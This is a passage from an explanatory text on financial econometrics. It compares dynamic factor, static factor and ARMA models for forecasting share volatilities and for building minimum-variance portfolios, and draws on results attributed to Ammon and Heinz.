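Gersing and colleagues found weak common components in financial volatilities, which suggests that delayed responses may well exist in such data. They used these components to trace how a worldwide market shock spreads, but did not test whether they are useful for forecasting.

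Volatility is persistent, which limits how much the weak component could add. In the earlier example of the slow series, if the factor had a correlation of 0.7 between successive months, the weak component would contain only 15 per cent of the common variance, and a regression like the one in Ammon and Heinz's static model would still give the best forecast.

Adding last month's factors to the static model left its total error almost unchanged. The shared error fell from 0.154 to 0.149, but the relative error rose from 0.347 to 0.354. If the static model were missing important delays of a month, the added factors should have improved it. The result is consistent with the lags containing some information about the market as a whole but adding too many coefficients for each share (usually three to five).

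The ARMA model with the same coefficients for all shares is stronger evidence against delays. Suppose its shocks contain a common part, $\lambda_i u_t$, and an idiosyncratic part, $\epsilon_{it}$. Because every share has the same filter $g(L)$, log-volatility is

$$x_{it} = \lambda_i\,g(L)u_t + g(L)\epsilon_{it}.$$

All shares then respond to the common shock with the same timing and differ only in the size of their response. The model is therefore static, with $g(L)u_t$ as its factor, and has no weak common component. It also forecasts each share from that share's past alone, using the other shares only to estimate the two coefficients. Yet its error is 0.496, practically the same as the dynamic model's 0.495.

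Matching the dynamic model's accuracy thus did not require giving each share its own pattern of delays. The dynamic model's small lead over the static model could instead come from lower estimation error. It needed only one common shock in most windows, and averaging over 100 orderings may also have helped.

### Portfolios built from the forecasts

These forecasts matter to investors because they affect how much risk a portfolio carries. Ammon and Heinz combined each set of volatility forecasts with the same forecasts of the correlations between shares, then chose the portfolio with the lowest predicted variance. The last column of the table gives the actual annual volatility of these portfolios. For comparison, a portfolio with equal amounts in every share had a volatility of 18.56 per cent.

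Doubling every volatility forecast would leave the portfolio unchanged, so only the errors in the forecasts relative to one another affect this result. This helps explain why the models with shared coefficients did best even though the errors common to all their forecasts were the largest among the seven models.

The dynamic model beat all three static versions in the main exercise, and again when Ammon and Heinz ruled out short positions, limited borrowing and trading, replaced the correlation model, or lengthened the window to 15 years. But separate ARMA models beat the dynamic model in all five exercises, sometimes by very little, and the models with shared coefficients did better still. Ammon and Heinz tested each portfolio only against the best one, so they do not show whether the gap between static and dynamic factors is statistically significant.

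With the 15-year window, the dynamic model's lead over the basic static model grew from 0.22 to 0.37 percentage points. A longer sample should improve the spectral estimate, but the evaluation also started five years later, so the two leads are not strictly comparable.

The ranking changed in turbulent years, as it had for US industrial production. The dynamic model produced a less volatile portfolio than the basic static model in five of the seven subperiods. The exceptions were 2005 to 2009, which includes the financial crisis, and 2020 to early 2025, which includes the pandemic. Volatility was 11.55 per cent for the dynamic model against 11.48 per cent for the static model in the first period, and 13.62 against 13.54 per cent in the second. These differences are far too small to establish a pattern on their own, and there was no sharp reversal like the one Forni and colleagues found in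 2008.
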